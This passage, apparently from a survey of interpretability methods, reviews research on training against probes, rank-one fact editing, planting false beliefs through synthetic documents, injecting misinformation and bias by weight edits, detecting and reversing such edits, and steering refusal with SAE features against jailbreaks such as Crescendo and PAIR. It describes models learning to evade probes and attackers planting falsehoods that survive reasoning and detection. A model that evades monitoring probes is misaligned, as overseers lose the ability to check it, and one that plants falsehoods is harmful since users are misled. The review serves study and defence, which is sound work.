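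Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model prevents evasion through changed activations, but not through changed wording. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for writing harmful text that a probe failed to detect. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so this part came from changed activations, and a frozen copy would have prevented it. The other 70% depended on the wording. Simple probes that read one token at a time were easier to evade than attention-based ones like Goodfire's reward probes.

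The task probably matters too. Gupta and Jenner's model could earn a high reward only by evading the probe, whereas Gemma could earn one by admitting when it did not know something. The essay therefore predicts that evasion is more likely in tasks where honest solutions are hard to find. It also cites an experiment on programming problems in which penalties from a probe with about 80% accuracy stopped the model from cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

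Results from other tasks are mixed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared two ways of training on a probe that detects toxic text. The probe kept working after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. When the probe's score was added to ordinary training on toxic text, the model still partly evaded the probe, and the method worked no better than the baselines. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that choosing actions by their SAE features could raise the internal reward well above that of random choices without making the robot more successful. Features that correlate with success are therefore not always useful as rewards, even when training has not taught the model to manipulate them.

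CASAL is meant to change the activations, so it has no frozen model between them and the objective. Yang and colleagues note that known and unknown questions become easier to separate after training, and take this as a sign that the model represents its own knowledge more clearly. But the loss directly rewards that separation, so a probe for familiarity would score better after training even if behaviour had not improved. The increase in abstentions on unknown questions is better evidence.

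*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this kind of work but argues that retraining the probe every hundred steps or so is more worrying than keeping it fixed. Training against a probe that keeps adapting could produce a model whose activations no probe can read easily, whereas after training against a fixed probe, developers can probably train a new one. A commenter on the essay objects that interpretability tools should serve as an independent test of a model's alignment, and that selling their use in training to leading AI companies would undermine this. Developers can reduce the conflict by using some probes only for checks, but only if those probes do not miss the same things as the ones used in training.

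## Rewriting a stored fact, to correct it or to plant a falsehood

Training with probe rewards changes how a model handles false claims in general, whereas a weight edit is meant to correct a single fact. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a model that answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia. They trained a second network to calculate a change to the model's weights, and the edited model answered "Windhoek". Researchers still judge weight edits largely by the standards they set, which are that the model should give the new answer even when the question is reworded, and that its answers to other questions should stay the same.

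These standards don't require the new answer to be true. Most later experiments insert false answers on purpose, because if the model already knew the inserted answer, any edit would look successful.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

The best-known method is rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a procedure called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation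 is

P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, gave to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of a layer's two parts, the MLP and attention, separately, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points at this token and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

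### The rank-one edit

The first of an MLP's two weight matrices helps produce a vector k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that carries facts about the building. To change the building's stored location to Paris, an edit has to attach a new value to this key without changing the values of other keys.

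ROME gets k by averaging the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the MLP's output. A penalty discourages any v that changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a building. The final step changes the matrix:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

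Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is a single column times a single row. C is a table of how strongly ordinary keys use each direction, estimated from Wikipedia text.

For example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3). Then Λ = (−1, 3), and W' has rows (0, 0) and (3, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
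| (1, 0), the target | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), related | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 3) |

The target key now returns the new value, and the perpendicular key is unaffected. The related key also changes, although nobody meant to edit it. In general, another key q receives this share of the change:

(kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

For the related key, the share is 0.8. (It ends up at exactly (0, 3) by coincidence.) A model's keys for two similar subjects, such as two physicists, may overlap in the same way.

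The matrix C limits this damage by moving the edit into directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Suppose k = (1, 1) and ordinary keys use the first direction heavily, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. A key (1, 0) then receives 10% of the change, compared with 50% if C were the identity. A key (0, 1) receives 90%, so reducing the change to common keys increases the change to rare ones.

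### What ROME changes

Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact, in which each edit replaces a true fact with a false one. The first two columns of the table show the percentage of cases in which the model rated the false answer more probable than the true one. The last column shows the percentage in which it still rated the true answer more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect. Fine-tuning here means training a single layer on the new fact in the ordinary way.

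| Model and method | Original wording | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| with fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| with fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| with ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was much more precise than fine-tuning. However, the scores only compare two answers, and the margin between them varies. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer led the true one by 98 percentage points on the original wording but by 63 on rewordings.

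The edit also works in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" does not change the answer to "What is the famous landmark in Seattle?", which needs its own edit. The model may also make up details to go with the new fact. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. A true correction could have the same side effect, since the edit supplies only one new fact and the model generates the related details without a reliable source.

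### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Editing a fact can work at layers other than those where causal tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and edited each one at several layers. ROME seems to follow from causal tracing, because it edits the kind of layer where tracing finds the fact. But many of the facts appeared to sit outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, and editing within that range still worked.

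At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, where the best layers for tracing and editing roughly coincided.

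ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change in probability at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures, models and data sets. They also tried four variants of the task that might suit tracing better. Tracing results were related to editing success in one, which used noisy inputs and pushed the model towards the correct answer, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

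One plausible explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that researchers have found where the model stores a fact, or that the old fact is gone.

### How deeply a model takes up a new fact

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still give directions to it from Seattle's airport. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) proposes measuring "belief depth", or how far an inserted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. It tests whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations on the claim resemble those on true statements.

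They inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in four groups of decreasing plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- recent events that the training data contradicts, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
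- claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

They compared three ways of inserting a claim. The first is a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote. The second is AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that confines the weight change to directions ordinary keys do not use. The third is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes 40,000 invented news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that treat the claim as true, and the target model trains on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

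Slocum and colleagues tested generality with tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For instance, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should assume the higher temperature when it writes software for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not do this, while models given the prompt or the document training generally did, except on many of the least plausible claims.

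Prompted models often gave up the false claim when challenged, and AlphaEdit also did poorly. In one challenge, the model was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. When Slocum and colleagues gave a document-trained Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically, the false claims survived at about the same rate as with less reasoning. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

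The results for activations are harder to interpret. A probe trained on simple true and false statements classified most of the claims the model had learned from training documents as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. A truth probe would therefore be little help in finding such a falsehood. But the probe gave similar results for prompted models, which abandoned the same claims under pressure. Passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is deeply embedded.

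In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues inserted 20 false and 20 true claims together into Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to separate the false from the true, always testing on a topic left out of the probes' training. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Some of their success may come from style, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

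Document training was weakest on claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variance in most measures of success. This is fairly encouraging for correcting errors, since a true correction is usually plausible, but it also means that the easiest falsehoods to plant are those a reader is least likely to question.

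Without precautions, a model trained on a false story about a drug's approval tends to mention the drug in answers to loosely related questions. Adding the ordinary web pages to the training data reduces this. Starting each invented document with a fixed marker that the model doesn't learn to produce also helps, because it ties the tendency to mention the drug to the marker.

Slocum and colleagues developed their procedure on the same Llama model they later tested, and the results were sometimes weaker in other model families. But among models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger ones took up the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which swaps one short answer for another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break descriptions of several paragraphs into single-sentence swaps. Using more swaps per claim did not help.

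### Editing through background stories

A comparison in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit on the short facts it was designed for and also found shallow changes. The paper starts from the observation that a model may name the new prime minister correctly but be unable to name the prime minister's wife.

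Their method first puts the new fact into a short story that explains how it came about. If the fact is that Robert Sterling is now the CEO of McDonald's, the story covers his appointment and background. The model then writes questions that need this fact as an intermediate step, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. A second copy, the student, usually sees only the question, and training brings its answers close to the teacher's by minimising

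KL(p_teacher(answer | story, question) ‖ p_student(answer | question)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. After training, the model no longer needs the story.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on realistic changes, such as new officials and chief executives. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers when the model responds immediately and when it reasons step by step first. "Ordinary training" means fine-tuning on direct questions about the new facts.

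| Method | Reworded question | Question that needs the fact as a step | Question that combines new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 / 6.2 | 3.0 / 0.9 | 13.5 / 19.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 13.5 | 4.3 / 3.6 | 15.6 / 20.8 |
| Ordinary training | 100 / 97.7 | 86.5 / 83.5 | 36.5 / 37.5 |
| Background stories | 99.4 / 97.1 | 93.8 / 94.4 | 71.9 / 99.0 |

The weight edits mostly failed when the model reasoned before answering. AlphaEdit's success on the exact wording used for the edit fell from 96.5% to 17.5%. Since many current models reason by default, high scores on direct questions are now a poor measure of how useful an edit is.

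Ordinary training did surprisingly well, and the stories had their clearest advantage on questions that combine several new facts. The scores suggest there were only about 32 of these questions. Part of the gain came from training on reasoning questions. When Gao and colleagues trained the student on direct questions instead, it still scored 84.4% on the combined-fact questions with reasoning, compared with 99.0% for the full method.

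Implausible facts again caused problems. On a data set with claims such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", the model answered 89.0% of multi-step questions correctly without reasoning but 43.6% with it. In one example, the model's reasoning included the inserted fact but described it as fictional, and the model reverted to its earlier knowledge. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the 43.6% to 83.0%.

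Slocum and colleagues found almost no effect of reasoning in the same model. They trained it on thousands of documents per claim, and only two of their six claims were flagrantly false, which may explain the difference. The form of the training text also matters. Gao and colleagues' method was much less effective when they replaced the stories with bare facts. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents needed to state the claim directly and consistently, but that realism mattered much less.

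### Thousands of edits

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relies on edits will need many of them. MEMIT, which extends ROME to large numbers of facts, can insert thousands in one batch, but adding them one after another is much harder. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. By about 2,000 edits, with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model no longer took in new facts and had lost much of its ability to tell positive from negative sentences in a standard test. The model still worked when all 10,000 edits were made in one batch.

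The reason is how the changes add up. Liu and colleagues calculated upper limits on the size of the edited weights. When each edit ignores the earlier ones, as in MEMIT, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit takes earlier keys into account, and its limit rises only with the logarithm of that number. When edits are made together in a batch, the change has a fixed limit. These limits describe only the worst case, but their order matches the experimental results.

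Their solution updates the weights so that the result after every edit equals that of a single batch. If old and new keys count equally, their formula simplifies to

W' = W + (v − Wk)(A⁻¹k)ᵀ.

This is close to ROME's formula, except that A starts as C and gains kkᵀ for every edit, including the current one. The method therefore protects earlier edits in the same way as ordinary knowledge. The equality is mathematically exact, but in computation rounding errors can build up over a long sequence of edits, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

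Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that a model's general abilities depend on the dominant directions of its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their remedy protects these directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) selects different layers for different facts. It also reports good results after 20,000 edits, by which point models edited with earlier methods often produced nonsense or lost the facts edited first.

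These large numbers come mostly from short questions with short answers. Harder tests show problems much sooner. When *EvoEdit* (2025) tested inserting free-text passages instead of single facts, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had lost much of the earlier material by 500 edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured whether edited models still followed instructions when using the new facts. Its own method's score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found only slight drift, with accuracy on the first fact falling from 55.0% to 53.5% over five edits, but that is too few edits to say much about a model that needs regular updates.

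### Edits that plant misinformation

Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that others could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, measured how well this worked on five older open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They distinguished false claims about everyday matters, such as vaccines containing microchips, from false claims in specialist language.

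ROME raised the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that repeated a planted everyday claim from 1% to 90%, or to 70% when the question was reworded. For specialist claims, the share reached 52%, or 47% with reworded questions. Results varied a lot between models, and in Alpaca ROME succeeded with only 45% of the everyday claims. Putting the false claim in the prompt usually worked better than changing the weights, but a prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, while an edit to the weights affects everyone who downloads the model.

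Chen and colleagues also inserted sentences that linked a bad trait to a gender or race. In Llama 3 8B, biased answers to the matching questions rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 25 test cases of each kind. They also report that inserting a single sentence about women made models more biased on unrelated questions, including some about race. General knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the edit.

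Later results from Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker who used ROME to plant a claim as implausible as microchips in vaccines would often fail if the model reasons before it answers. Training on invented documents is a greater concern, because plausible claims planted this way survive both reasoning and argument.

### Finding and undoing an edit

Early methods for detecting edits required a list of facts that someone might have changed. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the edited weights. They mostly studied ROME and a close variant, with one edit per model.

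To identify the planted answer, they make 600 edits of their own and put each edited matrix into the model in turn. They then train the other weights in that layer so that the model, given a fixed meaningless input, outputs the answer each edit was meant to produce. The trained model can then output the planted answer from an edited matrix that was not used in training.

Undoing the edit needs no training. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which the singular value decomposition sorts by size:

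W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u and v are vectors of length 1, and σ gives the size of each piece. ROME's change is a rank-one matrix, often a large one, so it tends to show up in the first few pieces. Youssef and colleagues delete up to 15 of these. The table shows percentages for each model at the number of deletions that restored the most original answers. "Unfamiliar relations" means kinds of fact that did not appear in the training edits.

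| Model | Planted answer identified | Same, unfamiliar relations | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

These results are strong for a method that works without the original weights or the question. They also show that the old fact often remains in the edited matrix, so overwriting a private person's details this way would not reliably remove them.

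Both methods work less well in the newer models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix is almost identical to the planted change (a cosine similarity of 0.98), but in Llama 3 the similarity is only 0.20 and the edit is spread over several pieces. Deleting the largest pieces may also harm the model's general abilities, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, depend on these dominant directions. Anyone who repairs a model this way should test those abilities afterwards.

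Identifying the planted answer doesn't show whether it is false. In one of Youssef and colleagues' examples, an edit changes the model's answer for the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, which is a correction. An inspector who recovered only "Friedrich Merz" would still have to work out which question the edit concerns and then check the answer.

Document training is harder to find this way because it changes many weights in many layers, but it leaves other traces. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted claim, probably because the invented documents had presented it as surprising. An attacker might prevent this by removing such wording. With access to the original model, an inspector can also compare the two models' activations on ordinary web pages. Without the precautions described above, the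 differences pointed clearly to the planted subject, even though the pages were unrelated to it.

Provenance checks, which establish where a file came from, solve a narrower problem. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, and anyone who downloads a copy can recalculate it. Even a single edited weight would change it. This protects people who want an exact copy of an official release, since they can discard a copy that fails the check and download the original.

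However, many shared models are open models that people have adapted to a language or a profession, so their fingerprints are expected to differ from the original's. Subtracting the original weights would reveal a lone ROME edit, because the difference would be a rank-one matrix in a single layer. If the adapted model has also had ordinary training, the edit is mixed in with thousands of legitimate changes. A digital signature can then show who published the model, which helps if the publisher has a reputation to lose, but it can't show that the model's facts are correct. It also doesn't help when the original developer has put the falsehood there, whether by mistake, for profit or because a government requires it.

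## Refusing sensitive questions by amplifying a refusal feature

Chat models usually decline to explain how to build a weapon because their developers trained them to refuse such requests. This differs from abstention, since the model may be able to answer correctly. Users can get around refusal training with jailbreaks, prompts that, for example, disguise a harmful request as fiction or build up to it over several messages. If one feature drives refusal, a developer could make the model harder to jailbreak by amplifying that feature, without retraining the model.

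O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. The steered model refused many more harmful requests, but it also refused many harmless ones and became much worse at exam questions and school mathematics.

### Finding the feature

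They trained a top-k SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers. At each token, a top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features (here, k = 32) and sets the rest to zero.

To find candidate features, the researchers gave the model a single prompt requesting a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and identified 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, some written as role play or hypothetical scenarios.

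Without steering, the model refused 58% of the harmful prompts in this sample. Steering with only 13 of the 52 features raised the refusal rate. Feature 22373 raised it to 97% and feature 20528 to 84%, while a feature linked to Western philosophy lowered it to 34%. A feature's activity during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that it causes refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 for their main tests, clamped to 10 or 12. The clamp stays on whatever the user asks.

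### More refusals and lower scores

The table gives percentages. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. In Crescendo, another language model starts with an innocent question to Phi-3 Mini and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. The system prompt was an instruction to Phi-3 Mini not to produce harmful or misleading content. "Attention steering" makes 64 of Phi-3 Mini's attention heads attend more to that prompt.

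| Method | Harmful refused, Wild Guard | Harmless refused, Wild Guard | Harmless refused, XSTest | Crescendo attacks that succeeded | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 34.4 | – | 57.5 | 76.9 |
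| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |

Clamped to 12, feature 22373 added 38 points to refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts and 62 points to refusals of harmless ones. It mostly made the model more inclined to refuse anything, rather than better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Feature 20528 was more selective, adding 21 points on harmful prompts and 13 on harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature with the largest effect on harmful prompts, which was the less selective of the two. Clamping both to 12 was even worse, making the model refuse 90% of the harmless prompts and solve only 8% of the mathematics problems.

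Steering also made the model more resistant to gradual persuasion, but not immune. Even at 12, 45% of the Crescendo attacks that asked for Molotov cocktail instructions succeeded, although the feature came from a refusal of exactly that request. The system prompt looks slightly better than steering on this test, but its average attack success rate of 29% is unreliable. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues report 71% for what seems to be the same prompt, since its single-turn scores are identical. They see the discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as judge.

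Weaker clamps worked well against attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the request. Clamping both features to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%. MMLU accuracy fell by only three points, and performance in mathematics did not fall. However, the strings had been optimised against the unsteered model, and an attacker with the weights could optimise them against the steered one. Clamping feature 22373 to 4 only cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, from 91% to 87%. It took a clamp of 12 to cut the rate to 10%.

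The trade-off was milder in Llama 3.1 8B at low clamp values. O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate SAE for this model and found a refusal feature in the same way. A clamp of 1.5 raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 73% and refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 7%, with little change in the benchmark scores. But raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 added only two percentage points to refusals of harmful prompts and cut accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 7%. A developer would have to test every setting, because a small increase can badly damage the model's performance.

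### Why unrelated answers get worse

The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it answered more questions incorrectly. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. Its accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which it picked option C far more often than the unsteered model did. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction explains little of the drop, since replacing the activations with unclamped reconstructions lowered MMLU accuracy by only about two points.

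O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism, but the clamping formula suggests part of it. The clamp adds (c − z)d to the activation. If a later layer reads some other piece of information along a direction w, the clamp changes that reading by

(c − z)(w·d).

With c − z = 12 and an overlap w·d of only 0.1, the reading shifts by 1.2 at every token. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable. In normal use, the interference is small because few features are active at once and their values are moderate. A strong, permanent clamp increases the interference by holding a feature at a high value on every token.

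A large addition also weakens the rest of the activation. Each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the clamp adds a perpendicular vector of the same length. The sum has length 14.1, so after rescaling, the original content has about 71% of its former strength. The edit happens early in the network, and 26 later layers compute with the result.

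Amplifying features unrelated to refusal can do similar damage. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified the philosophy feature, benchmark scores in some cases fell even further than with the refusal feature. The model attributed the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing, and it answered a question about sabotaging a neighbour's brakes by discussing sabotage as a philosophical concept. It still gave the right location for the United Nations headquarters, so the damage was uneven.

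The refusal feature may also be less specific than its label suggests. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the feature's own value instead of setting it to a constant, so that the edit would have no effect where the feature was absent. MMLU accuracy still fell, from 69% to 44% with a multiplier of 250 and to 2% with a multiplier of 500. The feature is evidently weakly active on ordinary exam questions. This activity could be noise or reflect some other role the feature plays, and researchers who label a feature by the passages that activate it most would not notice it.

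### Prompting, adapters and SAE features

Even if amplifying a feature works, it may not be the best way to control a model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods with ordinary prompting and fine-tuning on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels and tried to make the models work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

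3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. The table shows averages over both models. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on examples of the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
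|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.894 |
| LoRA adapter | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered answers was acceptable on all three criteria, compared with at least 45% of prompted answers. The average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the average for SAE steering stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17.

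Using labeled examples to pick the SAE feature greatly improved detection but not steering. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting truth is not the best one for steering towards it.

Some of the poor SAE scores may be due to bad labels. Another language model wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues say these often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Steering with a mislabeled feature will fail even if the feature controls something else well.

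Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, pursued this point. They labeled features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active and predicted the tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They scored the match between a feature and a tag as

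F1 = 2TP / (2TP + aFP + FN).

TP counts posts where the feature correctly predicted the tag, FP counts posts where it wrongly predicted the tag, and FN counts posts where it missed the tag. The weight a increases the penalty for false predictions and is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped rare tags, as well as features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

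In Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way scored much higher than in AxBench, but still lower than prompting. For several forums, they came close to the LoRA adapter's score. Choosing features only by how well they matched the tags worked nearly as well as the full procedure, so a good label can be a useful guide to what a feature does.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took the adapter's score from AxBench instead of training adapters for their own tags. The tags are simpler than the AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on them, perhaps because the model understood them better, and a LoRA adapter might have too. They partly answer this objection by looking at the concept rating alone, where the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed. This is good evidence that the labels improved, but weaker evidence that SAE steering has caught up with fine-tuning.

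Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, whereas AxBench required a method to steer towards each of 500 given concepts. A developer who wants to restrict a particular subject can't choose a different one to suit the SAE, which may not have a good feature for it. But one good feature is enough, and O'Brien and colleagues found two for refusal from a single prompt. Neither AxBench nor the reply tested refusal, so their scores don't show which method would be best for it.

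### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

A clear label does not guarantee that a feature steers well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which other texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

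They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's τ, which for rankings without ties is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The rank correlation between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers was 0.298, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, somewhat more than the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with more than 500, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering.

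Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. They amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j,

where the sum runs over the k most probable next tokens. A low value means that the model gives its leading candidates high probabilities. Features that changed C_k a lot in either direction were candidates for steering.

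| Model | No selection | Best earlier method | Selection by C_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier method, but these scores correspond to improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Selection clearly helps, although even the best score is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

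They also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features, based on a τ of −0.07 with an interval that includes zero. But this τ measures the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the final scores might still be related to interpretability.

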